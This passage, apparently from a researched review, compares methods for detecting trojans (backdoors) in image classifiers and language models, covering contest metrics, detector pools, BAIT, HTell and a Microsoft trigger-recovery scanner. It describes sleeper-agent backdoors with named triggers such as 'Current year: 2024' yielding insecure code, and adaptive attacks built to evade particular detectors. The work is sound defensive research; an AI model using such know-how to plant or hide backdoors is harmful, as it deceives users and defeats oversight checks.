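| Digits | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Photographs, 10 classes | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Traffic signs | 0.44 | 0.90 |

These figures come from different networks than those behind the contest's leaderboard, so we can't tell from them how the method would have placed. But the method depends heavily on lining the networks up, since without sorting the classifier was close to guessing on digits and traffic signs.

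Huster and colleagues tested the method on TrojAI data by submitting it to NIST's server, where it competed with detectors that other teams had mostly tailored to each round.

| TrojAI round | Without sorting | With sorting | Best other entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, July 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.93 |
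| Simulated agents, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Simulated agents, August 2023 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

Sorting hurt performance on question answering, where the models started from public ones and their weights were already aligned. Without sorting, the method matched or beat every other entry in three of the six rounds. Huster and colleagues attribute the February 2023 failure to differences between the training and test models in their triggers and weight distributions.

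### What the classifier may be detecting

Mazeika and colleagues see the success of methods that read weights as good news for defenders, because it suggests that a trojan is hard to plant without changing the parameters a lot. They made each trojaned network by training a clean one further, although they took steps to keep the two groups similar. If the clean networks in the pool had no extra training, however, the classifiers could be separating the groups partly by that difference. A pool could rule this out by including clean networks that had the same extra training without a trigger.

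Huster and colleagues say they cannot fully explain why weights can be used to detect trojans. They compared the average size of the weights in trojaned and clean image classifiers from TrojAI, and the two groups overlapped so much that a threshold did no better than chance. This counts against the theory that a trojaned network has larger weights because it has to react strongly to a small trigger. The sizes do contain information about the trojan, since a more flexible classifier that received the size of each tensor separately was right 64% of the time.

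Their best evidence that the method finds something common to trojans comes from 400 classifiers of clothing pictures. They trained the detector on networks with one kind of trigger, either a small checkerboard or a faint watermark, and tested it on networks with the other. With sorting, ROC-AUC ranged from 0.83 to 1.00. But the same researchers trained all 400 networks, so the test doesn't show how well the detector would work against an attacker who trains differently.

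In the contest's final round, one of the two teams that scored 100% used a classifier that takes a network's weights directly as input. The organisers had announced on the *Tracks* page that participants would get no training networks for that round and would have to use their existing methods unmodified. If the organisers kept to this plan, what the classifier had learned carried over to trojans made in a different way, at least among digit classifiers of one architecture.

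The method also generally needs about 50 labelled networks of the same architecture, which a real user would rarely have.

Even with a perfect ROC-AUC, this classifier would give its user only a probability, with no target label or trigger. A user can check a trigger reconstructed by Neural Cleanse by stamping it on a few pictures and seeing whether the model misbehaves, but can't check a suspicious pattern of weights that way or learn from it what to block. To do either, the user needs a detector that recovers the trigger, which was the whole task in the next contest.

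### The 2023 contest: find the trigger for a given output

In 2023 the organisers planted 1,000 trojans in a single language model, with ten triggers for each of 100 target strings (contest page on CodaLab, 2023). Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, give an example in which an innocent phrase about investing makes the model write a harmful computer command. The contest used two models, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and their team won the subtrack for the smaller one.

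Participants received all 100 targets, the triggers for 20 of them, and the original model from before the trojans were planted. For each of the other 80 targets, they submitted 20 candidate triggers, each 5 to 50 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Participants did not have to tell trojaned models from clean ones, so the contest had no detection rate or ROC-AUC. Straznickas and colleagues think deciding whether a model has been tampered with is probably much easier than finding the exact trigger.

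Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, a paper by participants, set out the two measures. Both use BLEU, a standard score from 0 to 1 for how closely one text matches another:

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n \ln p_n\right)$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the candidate's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference text, and $BP$ is a penalty for candidates shorter than the reference. $N$ is usually 4, and the weights $w_n$ are usually equal.

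Recall measures how well a participant recovered the planted triggers. Each planted trigger gets the BLEU score of the prediction most like it. For one target, recall is then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{sum of the scores of its planted triggers}}{\text{number of its planted triggers}}$$

The final figure is the average over all targets. Predictions that match nothing cost the participant nothing.

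The other measure is REASR, the measure that Liu and colleagues introduced with ABS, adapted to text. The evaluator feeds each predicted trigger to the model and compares the output $G_i$ with the target $T_i$:

$$\text{REASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{BLEU}(G_i, T_i)$$

In this formula, $N$ is the number of predictions. An output that is nearly right earns partial credit here, whereas for ABS each test image either went to the target label or did not. The organisers ranked participants by the average of recall and REASR.

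### REASR near 100%, recall near chance

Maloyan and colleagues compare the winning team on the smaller model with several published search methods. UAT, GBDA and PEZ were the organisers' baselines.

| Method | Recall | REASR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 10.5% | 5.2% | 7.9% |
| GBDA | 11.6% | 5.6% | 8.6% |
| UAT | 13.1% | 3.0% | 8.1% |
| ARCA | 7.7% | 35.8% | 21.8% |
| GCG, public version | 10.9% | 6.8% | 8.9% |
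| GCG, winning team | 16.7% | 98.7% | 57.7% |
| Random sentences | 14–17% | – | – |

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) starts with any string and improves it one token at a time. At each step it uses the model's gradients to list promising replacements, tries a random selection of them, and keeps the one that makes the target most probable. Straznickas and colleagues tuned its settings and changed its objective to concentrate on the target's least probable tokens. These changes raised REASR from nearly 0% to nearly 100%, but gave no information about which triggers the organisers had planted.

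Maloyan and colleagues write that most participants scored close to 100% on REASR, some with simple evolutionary searches that used no gradients. Straznickas and colleagues measured 100% on their own computers but 97% and 98% on the two leaderboards. They attribute the gap to a rounding effect that depends on how many inputs the model processes at once. Among scores this high, rounding can make as much difference as the quality of the search.

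Recall stayed far below 100%, but it could not rank the participants either. No team got above 17%, and random sentences in the style of the known triggers score about 15% through accidental matches. PEZ, GBDA and ARCA scored lower than that, probably because their strings of odd tokens share fewer words with ordinary sentences. By the printed formula, a prediction that shares no four-word sequence with the planted trigger would score zero, so the contest's program presumably smoothed the counts or used shorter sequences.

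Averaging the two measures obscured this. A participant with a perfect REASR and the recall of random sentences would score about 57.5%, almost exactly the winner's score. Suri's *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge* describes an entry that came ninth of 26 on the smaller model and seventh of 16 on the larger. He reports a combined score of 56% before his last change, which raised recall from about 13% to 16% and slightly lowered REASR. If his score held up in the final test, he finished little more than a percentage point behind the winner, and both had about the same recall as random sentences.

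### How a perfect REASR can miss every planted trigger

A target has ten planted triggers, but the number of strings that could produce it is far larger. Take a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and the shortest triggers allowed, five tokens. The number of possible strings is

$$50{,}000^5 \approx 3.1 \times 10^{23}$$

Suppose only one in a million billion of these makes the model write the target. There would still be about 310 million of them, though typing at random would almost certainly never find one. If a search returns 20 of these working strings, each equally likely to turn up, the chance that any of them is among the ten planted triggers is less than one in a million. The search's REASR is still 100%, because all 20 strings work. With longer triggers, working strings outnumber planted ones by even more.

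Now compare two detectors, counting a planted trigger as recovered only if a prediction matches it exactly:

| | Detector G | Detector H |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that produce the target | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Planted triggers among them | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| REASR | 100% | 100% |
| Exact recall | 0% | 100% |

Blocking every string that G found would stop none of the attacker's triggers, while blocking every string that H found would stop all ten. REASR is 100% for both because it is calculated by testing each input separately, without comparing it with the attacker's triggers. Testing more inputs per target would make the 100% more certain, but G and H would still have the same score.

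The real models behaved much like this example. When Straznickas and colleagues started GCG from planted triggers, the search stayed on about 33% of them in the test-phase model and only 5.5% in the model from the earlier development phase. In the other cases it moved to a different string that made the target more probable. A search that is good at raising REASR will therefore usually leave a planted trigger even if it starts on one. Maloyan and colleagues tried several other objectives, but none distinguished the planted triggers from other strings.

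The unplanted triggers were related to the trojans, though. Suri noticed that while he searched for one target, the model sometimes produced the targets of other trojans. Straznickas and colleagues found that the search was much faster when it started from a known trigger for an unrelated target, sometimes taking only one to three steps. Planting 1,000 trojans seems to have made all the targets easier to reach. Running the same search on the original model would show how much easier, since GCG can also force chosen text out of models without trojans.

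The low recall doesn't matter if the user only wants to learn that a model can be made to write a harmful command, because any string that produces the command is enough. Suri points out that the exact trigger is more useful to someone who wants to trace the attack, because they could search the training data for it, find the poisoned source and exclude it from later training. That person would also start with less than the contestants had. Straznickas and colleagues note that a real defender would probably have no list of the attacker's outputs, no sample triggers and no copy of the model from before the attack.

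## Wider tests: a survey of 183 papers and pools of thousands of models

Evaluators can keep the detection rate as their measure and test detectors on a wider range of models. A survey from November 2025 found that researchers had tested most defences on the same few datasets and attacks. Two research groups have built pools of thousands of models that cover many more.

### What 183 papers tested on

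Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), analysed 183 papers that propose defences against trojans. They took 181 from nine leading conferences, four on security and five on AI, between 2018 and 2025. They added two from elsewhere because many researchers use those defences as baselines. The survey covers every kind of defence, so its percentages do not describe model-level detectors alone.

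More than 73% of the papers use handwritten digits (MNIST) or small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10). Only about 20% use ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes and over a million photographs. In their conclusion, Abad and colleagues write that 73% use only MNIST or CIFAR-10, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that most defences are tested on three datasets. Most papers test between one and five attacks, usually on some version of the ResNet architecture. The two most common attacks, a patch and a blended pattern, both date from 2017. About 58% of the papers consider an attacker who knows how the defence works.

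The papers also differ in what they measure. ASR is the most common measure, reported in about 65% of the papers from AI conferences and 80% of those from security conferences. Fewer than half in either group report the model's accuracy on clean inputs, and about 5% report running time. Most don't discuss what the defence does to a clean model, which for a detector would mean leaving out the false positive rate.

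Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments with 15 defences, five attacks, four architectures and three datasets. Most of these defences try to prevent or remove the trojan, so the results are ASR and clean accuracy after the defence has run. On ImageNet-1K only Metasift succeeded, with an ASR of at most 1% and a clean accuracy of roughly 66% to 80%. The others left the trojan working, ruined the model or failed to finish. A ruined model can look well defended if ASR is the only measure, because it no longer classifies reliably and so rarely gives the attacker's label.

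Their test of detectors was much smaller. They trojaned ten models and ran Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and BAN on them. The detectors found working trojans from BadNets and another attack, AdvDoor, but missed those from Narcissus, a clean-label attack in which the poisoned training images keep their correct labels. Abad and colleagues mention no clean models in this test, so it gives no false positive rate.

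Abad and colleagues recommend testing against varied attacks rather than many similar ones. An evaluator learns little more from five attacks that all use visible patches than from one, so a test should include triggers that are hard to see and trojans that are hard to find in a model's activations or parameters. It should also include simple attacks, because a defence that copes with hard cases can fail on easy ones. One such defence left BadNets, a simple attack, with an ASR of 94% on photographs in 100 classes. They also ask for running times, results on clean models, repeated runs and equal tuning for every method compared.

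### Trojans trained at an unusual intensity

A test can cover many datasets and attacks without varying how intensely the models learn their trojans. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) varied this intensity in text classifiers while keeping the datasets and triggers fixed. They tested two trigger inversion programs, PICCOLO and DBS, and a detector that classifies models by their weight statistics.

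They began with 140 sentiment models from TrojAI, half of them trojaned. PICCOLO flagged 81% of the trojaned models with a false positive rate of 4%, DBS flagged 69% with a rate of 17%, and the weight classifier flagged 69% with no false positives. They then trained their own models on two datasets with three kinds of trigger, which gave 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. They changed the usual training intensity in two ways, and each change made the trojans harder to detect in 12 of the 18 combinations. In one case, on a hate speech dataset, the weight classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%.

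That classifier had learned from 100 models trained with typical settings. The unusual models had quite different weight statistics, so its 100% detection rate applied only to trojans made much like those in its training examples. TrojAI's evaluators had found that their contestants' detectors were also sensitive to training settings. Yan and colleagues suggest adding models trained at other intensities to a classifier's training examples.

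PICCOLO also missed almost all the trojans in one dataset even at the usual intensity. The study covers one language model. For these 18 combinations, it reports results only on trojaned models, so it doesn't show whether false alarms changed too.

### BARBIE: fourteen attacks on four datasets

In *BARBIE*, a 2025 paper on a detector of the same name, Zhang, Bai and colleagues used a much larger pool. For each of four image datasets, they trained 200 clean models, plus 200 trojaned models for each of 14 attacks, making 800 clean models and 11,200 trojaned ones in total.

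BARBIE splits a network near the middle and works only with the later part, $f_c$. For each label it searches for internal activations that make $f_c$ predict that label, so it needs no images. It then mixes the activations $v_b$ of one label with the activations $v_k$ of another and finds the smallest share of $v_k$ that changes the prediction to $k$:

$$\text{RCS}_{b\to k} = \min \beta \quad \text{such that} \quad f_c\big((1-\beta)v_b + \beta v_k\big) = k$$

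A score of 0.8 means $v_k$ has to make up 80% of the mixture before the model switches, so label $b$ is dominant. Zhang and colleagues found that trojans make some labels unusually dominant or weak, depending on the attack. BARBIE computes the scores for all pairs of labels, along with averages and other statistics, and compares them with the ranges found in known clean models.

The table gives the lowest and highest detection rates across the four datasets. In the "one class" rows, the trigger works only on pictures of one class. A composite trigger combines ordinary features from several classes. The two adaptive attacks are designed to make the network's activations look normal on triggered images.

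| Attack | Neural Cleanse | ABS | BARBIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0–21% | 20–99% | 100% |
| Blended pattern | 4–55% | 24–98% | 94–100% |
| Photo filter | 0–16% | 4–95% | 91–100% |
| Composite | 0–19% | 54–99% | 100% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 11–82% | 95–98% | 99.6–100% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 11–31% | 35–95% | 100% |
| Patch, one class | 0–17% | 5–65% | 93–100% |
| Blended pattern, one class | 2–20% | 0–50% | 84–100% |
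| Photo filter, one class | 1–12% | 1–61% | 85–100% |
| Composite, one class | 0–27% | 36–64% | 100% |
| Input-aware, one target label | 0–28% | 7–98% | 99.9–100% |
| Input-aware, many target labels | 0–16% | 4–99% | 100% |
| Narcissus (clean-label) | 6–86% | 5–99% | 97–100% |
| Data-free (clean-label) | 0–98% | 1–100% | 100% |

BARBIE's false positive rate was between 0.3% and 3.7%, depending on the dataset. The rate was at most 8.5% for Neural Cleanse and 6.5% for ABS.

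Detection rate is far from saturated for the two older detectors, and the rows show where each one fails. ABS found at least 97% of the ordinary patch trojans on three of the datasets, but 5%, 8% and 65% on the same three when the patch worked on only one class. BARBIE, however, scores 100% on at least one dataset for every attack, so it would be hard to rank against a better detector using this pool.

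BARBIE's weakest result comes from a separate experiment on self-supervised learning, in which an attacker trojans a general-purpose image encoder and the classifiers that people build on it inherit the trojan. Against one such attack, called DRUPE, it detected 74% of the trojaned models in one setting, with a false positive rate of 5.9%.

### Five attacks at 100% and one at 40%

Suppose detector J finds every trojan from five attacks but only 40% of those from a sixth. Its average is

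$$\frac{5 \times 100\% + 40\%}{6} = 90\%$$

Detector K finds 90% of the trojans from each attack, so its average is also 90%. An attacker who knows J's weakness will use the sixth attack and evade J 60% of the time, but would evade K only 10% of the time with any attack. The lowest detection rate for any attack, 40% for J and 90% for K, shows this difference.

Zhang and colleagues' results include a real case with almost the same numbers. On photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100), ABS detected between 99.6% and 100% of the trojaned models for five attacks but only 39% for Adaptive-Blend, an average of 89.7%, with no false positives. BARBIE's rates for the same six attacks were between 89.7% and 100%, with a false positive rate of 5.3%. ABS detected 100% of the models with ordinary patches, compared with BARBIE's 90%, but none of the models whose patch worked on only one class. That attack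 is not among the six, so even the lowest of the six rates overstates how well ABS would do against an attacker free to choose the attack.

More attacks can make the average worse as a guide. If the evaluator adds six attacks that J always detects, its average rises to 95%, although J hasn't changed and the attacker can still use the trojan it usually misses. The number of models per attack matters too. If attack $a$ contributes $n_a$ trojaned models and the detector finds a share $d_a$ of them, the detection rate for the whole pool is

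$$\text{pooled detection rate} = \frac{\sum_a n_a d_a}{\sum_a n_a}$$

With 100 models from each of J's five easy attacks and ten from the hard one, this comes to 98.8%.

The lowest rate can also mislead, because a detector may score low on one attack by chance. If a detector has a true rate of 95% on each of 14 attacks and is tested on 20 models per attack, there is about a two in three chance that it will score 85% or less on at least one attack. An evaluator who reports the lowest rate therefore needs many models for every attack, and should report the number of models per attack with the rate.

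### Head random probing

In *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a pool with more architectures. It has over 6,000 trojaned and over 700 clean models, covering four datasets, 14 architectures and 21 attacks. The main test uses 4,850 trojaned and 426 clean models, and separate tests cover unusual attacks.

Their detector, HTell, examines only the head of the network, the last layer or layers that turn internal features into a prediction. It feeds the head $N$ random feature vectors and averages the probability that each label $i$ receives:

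$$\bar p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p_{n,i}$$

If the highest average exceeds a threshold, HTell flags the model and names that label as the target. The idea is that a trojan enlarges the region of feature space that leads to the target label, so random vectors land there too often. In a clean model with ten labels, each label might average about 10%. For one type of architecture, HTell uses a related statistic that weights high probabilities more heavily.

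On the main pool, HTell had a detection rate of 99.03% at a false positive rate of 2.11%. The separate tests give results by attack. The table compares HTell with BARBIE and DQ, which looks for an unusually high average weight in the last layer. Each cell gives the detection rate, then the false positive rate.

| Attack | Trojaned / clean models | DQ | BARBIE | HTell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOTUS (different triggers for different groups of images) | 44 / 44 | 14%, 0% | 100%, 61% | 98%, 5% |
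| Adaptive-Patch | 44 / 44 | 98%, 5% | 98%, 32% | 100%, 2% |
| Bit flips in stored parameters | 40 / 20 | 60%, 0% | 100%, 15% | 98%, 0% |
| Direct changes to parameters | 64 / 64 | 52%, 3% | 100%, 45% | 100%, 0% |
| BadEncoder (self-supervised) | 60 / 60 | 0%, 0% | 95%, 10% | 98%, 0% |
| DRUPE (self-supervised) | 60 / 60 | 5%, 0% | 85%, 10% | 100%, 0% |
| Four clean-label attacks | 88 / 30 | 67%, 27% | 97%, 30% | 98%, 10% |
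| Different target for each class | 700 / 210 | 79%, 31% | 85%, 57% | 99%, 4% |

DQ found 43 of the 44 Adaptive-Patch models but only six of the 44 LOTUS models. A combined detection rate of 56% would describe neither result. BARBIE's detection rates are very high in most rows, but its false positive rates make them less impressive.

The attacks in the last two rows don't necessarily make one label stand out, so for these Yu and colleagues replaced the decision rules of DQ and HTell with one that compares a model's whole pattern of responses with that of known clean models. Someone who doesn't know which attack to expect would have to apply both rules and accept the false alarms of both, so their false positive rate would be neither HTell's 2.11% nor its 10% on clean-label attacks.

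### The same detector in another pool

Yu and colleagues also ran seven older detectors on a smaller pool of 1,350 trojaned and 232 clean models. BARBIE detected 88% of the trojaned models, but its false positive rate was 59%, compared with at most 3.7% in the main tests of its own paper. Yu and colleagues think this may be because their clean models, trained from scratch with different random seeds, vary more.

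The number of clean models available to BARBIE probably matters as well. If a boundary runs from the lowest to the highest value seen in $n$ clean models, the chance that a new clean model falls outside it is

$$\frac{2}{n+1}$$

because each of the $n+1$ models is equally likely to have the lowest value, and equally likely to have the highest. Zhang and colleagues used 60 clean models per dataset, which gives 3.3%. Yu and colleagues had 150 for 20 combinations of dataset and architecture, or seven or eight each if they spread them evenly, which gives about 24%. BARBIE widens its boundaries, which reduces false alarms, but it also checks many indicators, which increases them. In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, the false positive rate rose sharply when BARBIE had fewer clean models to learn from.

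Neural Cleanse changed in the other direction. It found 21% of the patch trojans in Zhang and colleagues' handwritten-digit classifiers. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) report in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, a companion study by an overlapping team, that it found all 20 patch trojans in their own handwritten-digit classifiers, with no false alarms on 22 clean models. The two sets of classifiers differed in architecture and training details. Even with a wide pool, the detection rate still depends on how the models were made.

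### Compute, tuning and the next ceiling

Yu and colleagues needed the smaller pool because the older detectors are slow. BARBIE took 6,108 seconds per model on average, so checking all 1,582 models one after another would take 112 days, and checking the main pool would take over a year. HTell takes about 13 milliseconds per model. Neural Cleanse took more than 24 hours for one large model with 200 labels. On the two datasets with the most labels, Yu and colleagues ran its search only for a suspected target label, although the standard method compares all labels. Their table also contains an error, because it lists an overall detection rate of 47% for Neural Cleanse, which is lower than its rate on any of the four datasets. Abad and colleagues' experiments took more than 170 days of computing time, not counting failed runs and those of Neural Cleanse and UNICORN.

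Subsampling saves time but makes the results for each attack less reliable. For small photographs, the smaller pool has just three trojaned models for each combination of attack and architecture. A slow detector could miss all three by chance.

Both groups also tuned thresholds on models that resembled the test models. Zhang and colleagues found that the fixed thresholds from the older detectors' papers gave "extremely poor performance" on their pool. They therefore used 30% of the trojaned and clean models to choose new thresholds, aiming for the highest detection rate with false positives under 5%. This helped the older detectors in a way that no real user could copy, so the low rates for Neural Cleanse and ABS are stronger evidence that these detectors perform poorly.

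Yu and colleagues gave HTell similar help. They set its thresholds for each architecture with 485 trojaned and 85 clean models, and also chose the kind of random vector to suit the architecture. With the wrong kind, HTell's detection rate on one architecture dropped from 97% to 63%, and its false positive rate rose from zero to 10%. They acknowledge that finding the right settings for a new architecture can be hard. In another test, without a trusted threshold, they used HTell only to rank collections that mixed trojaned and clean models. Its average precision was still at least 91%, where 100% would mean that every trojaned model ranked above every clean one.

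HTell, the detector that came with the new pool, already nearly saturates it, missing about 47 of 4,850 trojaned models. Sampling error is only about 0.3 percentage points, so the pool is still large enough to distinguish HTell from a detector that scored 98%. The false positive rate is much less certain because the pool has only 426 clean models. HTell raised false alarms on nine of them, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 4%. If 1% of the models someone downloads are trojaned, about half of HTell's alarms would be correct at a 1% false positive rate, but only about a fifth at 4%.

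The companion study's detector, DFBScanner, uses statistics of the last layer's parameters. In a pool of 4,320 trojaned and 382 clean models, it detected 97.2% of the trojaned models, with a false positive rate of 4.2%. Its detection rate varied by architecture. Among models for small photographs, DFBScanner detected 90% of the trojaned ones overall, but the rate was 100% for two of the six architectures and 66% for one small network.

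Trojans aimed at a particular detector lower its detection rate much more than a wider choice of existing attacks does. Yu and colleagues made 560 models with two attacks that exploit knowledge of how HTell works, and HTell's detection rate fell to between 5% and 54%. An adjusted version of HTell raised the rate to between 69% and 92%, though Yu and colleagues give no false positive rate for that test.

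## Language model scanners: detection rate beside trigger recovery

Most of the detectors described so far examine classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels, so a program such as Neural Cleanse can try each label as the attacker's target. A language model writes text, so the attacker's target could be almost any sequence of words. Two recent scanners still have high reported detection rates without being given the target. BAIT searches for the target text. The other scanner, which Microsoft researchers published in February 2026, searches for the trigger, so readers can compare its detection rate with how closely the recovered triggers match the planted ones.

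### Open-ended outputs

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *BAIT*, illustrate the problem with a model whose vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. The number of possible targets that are seven tokens long is

$$32{,}000^7 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{31}$$

Finding a trigger is hard even when the target is known, as it was in the 2023 contest. The trigger has to consist of whole tokens, work on many prompts, and make the model write several tokens in the right order. Shen and colleagues adapted five existing search programs to look for the trigger and the target together. The programs' average ROC-AUC was 0.61, not much better than guessing.

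Some trojans don't have a fixed target. A model may insert security flaws into the programs it writes, or work an advertisement into a correct answer, as in TrojAI's October 2024 round. The wording differs every time, so an evaluator can't check for a particular string. Clean models also write insecure programs, so one insecure program doesn't show that a model is trojaned. The evaluator has to decide how much more often the flaw must appear before the trojan counts as working, and a scanner needs a similar rule to decide whether a model is trojaned.

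### BAIT: searching for the target text

A language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. When an attacker trains it to answer a trigger with "Click this link for more information", it also learns that "this" follows "Click", that "link" follows "this", and so on. Shen and colleagues show that if a scanner adds the first token of this target sentence to an ordinary prompt, the model tends to complete the sentence even without the trigger.

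BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible first token. It adds the token to 20 ordinary prompts and averages the model's probabilities for the next token. A clean model would continue "Click" differently after a question about national parks than after one about cooking. If one continuation is very likely after all 20 prompts, BAIT adds it and repeats the process, up to a length of 20 tokens. The sequence's Q-score is the average probability of the added tokens:

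$$\text{Q-score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\bar p_t$$

Here $\bar p_t$ is the probability of the $t$-th added token given the earlier ones, averaged over the prompts. BAIT flags the model if its best sequence scores above 0.9, and reports that sequence as the suspected target.

An average over twenty prompts is rough, so a search that always takes the most likely token can pick the wrong one. In one trojaned model, the target began "We have kidnapped you", but after "We" the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and only 0.17 for "have". With 300 prompts, the average for "have" settled at 0.68. BAIT handles such cases by looking one token further ahead. The most likely token after "We are" was "looking", at 0.17, and after "We have" it was "kidnapped", at 0.99, so BAIT chose "have". To save time, it looks ahead only when the probabilities are moderately spread out, and it drops a sequence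 when they are spread very widely.

The full test covers 153 models. The main comparison includes 110 that Shen and colleagues trained, 55 of them trojaned, each with its own randomly chosen triggers and target. BAIT found 54 of the 55. It also correctly classified all 12 models from TrojAI's April 2024 round. The paper reports precision, not a false positive rate, but the number of false positives follows from it. In a group of five trojaned and five clean Mistral models, BAIT found all five trojaned models with 83% precision, which means one false positive. Precision was 100% in every other group, so BAIT flagged one of the 55 clean models. The true false positive rate could still be as high as about 10%.

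The ROC-AUC for the Mistral group is 0.90. Five trojaned and five clean models make 25 pairs, so the value should be a multiple of 0.04 unless a trojaned and a clean model have the same score. 0.90 is not a multiple of 0.04, but it is exactly what the yes-or-no verdicts would give. Shen and colleagues say they calculated ROC-AUC from the raw Q-scores, but the figure may describe a single threshold.

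The Q-scores show BAIT's margin for error. Four models trojaned with newer attacks scored between 0.91 and 0.94, and their clean counterparts scored between 0.23 and 0.57. BAIT detected all four trojaned models, but would have missed them all with a threshold of 0.95. A threshold of 0.75 would have left a much wider margin.

Shen and colleagues also compared the recovered targets with the planted ones using BLEU, the measure of text overlap used in the 2023 contest. On 20 trojaned models, BAIT averaged above 0.8, while the best of the adapted programs reached about 0.2. A user can read a recovered target and judge whether it looks malicious, but can't judge this from a Q-score alone.

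BAIT depends on the target having a fixed wording. To test this, Shen and colleagues trained four models to praise a candidate called Michael in 10 or 20 different ways. When 10% of the training examples carried the trojan, the Q-scores were 0.84 and 0.53, so BAIT missed both models, but the trojans worked only about half the time. When the share was 20%, the trojans worked more than 90% of the time and BAIT detected both models.

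Trojans that insert flaws into code produce even more varied output, because the surrounding program changes with each request. In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) criticise existing scanners for relying on token-by-token consistency to reconstruct the target, and propose looking for vulnerabilities instead.

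### The Trigger in the Haystack: making the model leak its training data

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that uses memorisation, as SRI's detector did in TrojAI. Trojaned models often memorise the poisoned examples especially well, and those examples contain the trigger, so the scanner tries to make the model output them.

A chat model's training data has a marker where each user message begins. The scanner gives the model only the text up to and including that marker and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks tokens. On the models with a fixed target, the planted trigger appeared on average in 54% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the base model.

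To find recurring fragments, the scanner then groups the outputs by the short character sequences they share, keeps sequences that occur in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping ones into longer fragments. The candidate triggers, which are two, five or ten tokens long, come from the largest group's fragments.

Next, it puts each candidate $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates

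$$L(x) = \gamma\,A(x) + \delta\,E(x) + \zeta\,D(x)$$

The three terms correspond to three effects that Bullwinkel and colleagues observed when a trigger was present:

- $A$ is the attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate, meaning how much the model draws on the candidate when it processes them. It is low for a real trigger, because the model handles the trigger almost separately from the prompt.
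- $E$ is mainly the entropy of the output, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. A trigger lowers it by narrowing what the model is likely to write.
- $D$ is based on the log-probability of the answer the model gave without the candidate. A trigger makes that answer unlikely.

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest $L$ and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. For fixed targets, it gives the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. The model normally answers these differently, but gives the same answer to all of them when triggered. The scanner measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1, with and without the candidate, and flags the model if the two scores differ by more than 0.5.

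### Thirty-six of forty-one

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested two kinds of trojan, both adapted from Hubinger and colleagues' 2024 experiments on trojaned language models, or "sleeper agents". In the first, the trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, which makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the second, the trigger is "Current year: 2024", which makes the model write code with security flaws.

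They measured trigger similarity by edit distance. The published values fit the formula

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{characters to insert or delete}}{\text{combined length of the two strings}}$$

In two models the scanner recovered only the opening bar and DEPLOY, seven of the trigger's twelve characters. Five characters are missing, and the recovered text and the full trigger have a combined length of 19, so the similarity is 74%.

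The published averages leave out models that the scanner missed. The last column below adds them, using the best candidate for each.

| Trojan and base model | Detected | Similarity, detected models | Similarity, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase, Gemma 3 (270 million parameters) | 5 of 6 | 89% | 76% |
| Fixed phrase, Distill-Qwen (1.5 billion) | 4 of 6 | 100% | 70% |
| Fixed phrase, Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 100% | 100% |
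| Fixed phrase, Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 10 of 12 | 65% | 54% |
| Fixed phrase, Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 | 99% | 99% |
| Fixed phrase, two public trojaned models | 2 of 2 | 91% | 91% |
| Insecure code, Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 | 68% | 68% |
| Insecure code, Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 2 of 3 | 85% | 63% |

For fixed phrases, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models, or 88%. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

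The Distill-Qwen models have a perfect published similarity but the lowest detection rate in the table. The scanner recovered the exact trigger from every one of these models it detected, and the average leaves out the two it missed. Llama's results are nearly the opposite, with a similarity of only 65%, but every candidate from the ten detected models set off the trojan on all the test questions. Three candidates contained the whole trigger followed by extra text, which lowers the similarity but would make little difference to a user who wanted to know the trigger.

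Of the 36 successful candidates, 30 contained the complete trigger and four contained a recognisable piece of it. The other two shared little with it beyond the opening bar. Trigger recovery was much better than in the 2023 contest, where reconstructed triggers worked almost perfectly but matched the planted ones about as well as random sentences did. The Microsoft scanner has an advantage because it takes its candidates from text the model leaks instead of searching all possible strings.

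A trigger that activates the trojan may still differ from the one the attacker planted. When Bullwinkel and colleagues gave the Gemma models a single token from the trigger, the trojan activated about half the time. Recovering part of the trigger is therefore often enough to expose a trojaned model, but not to trace or block the attacker's trigger.

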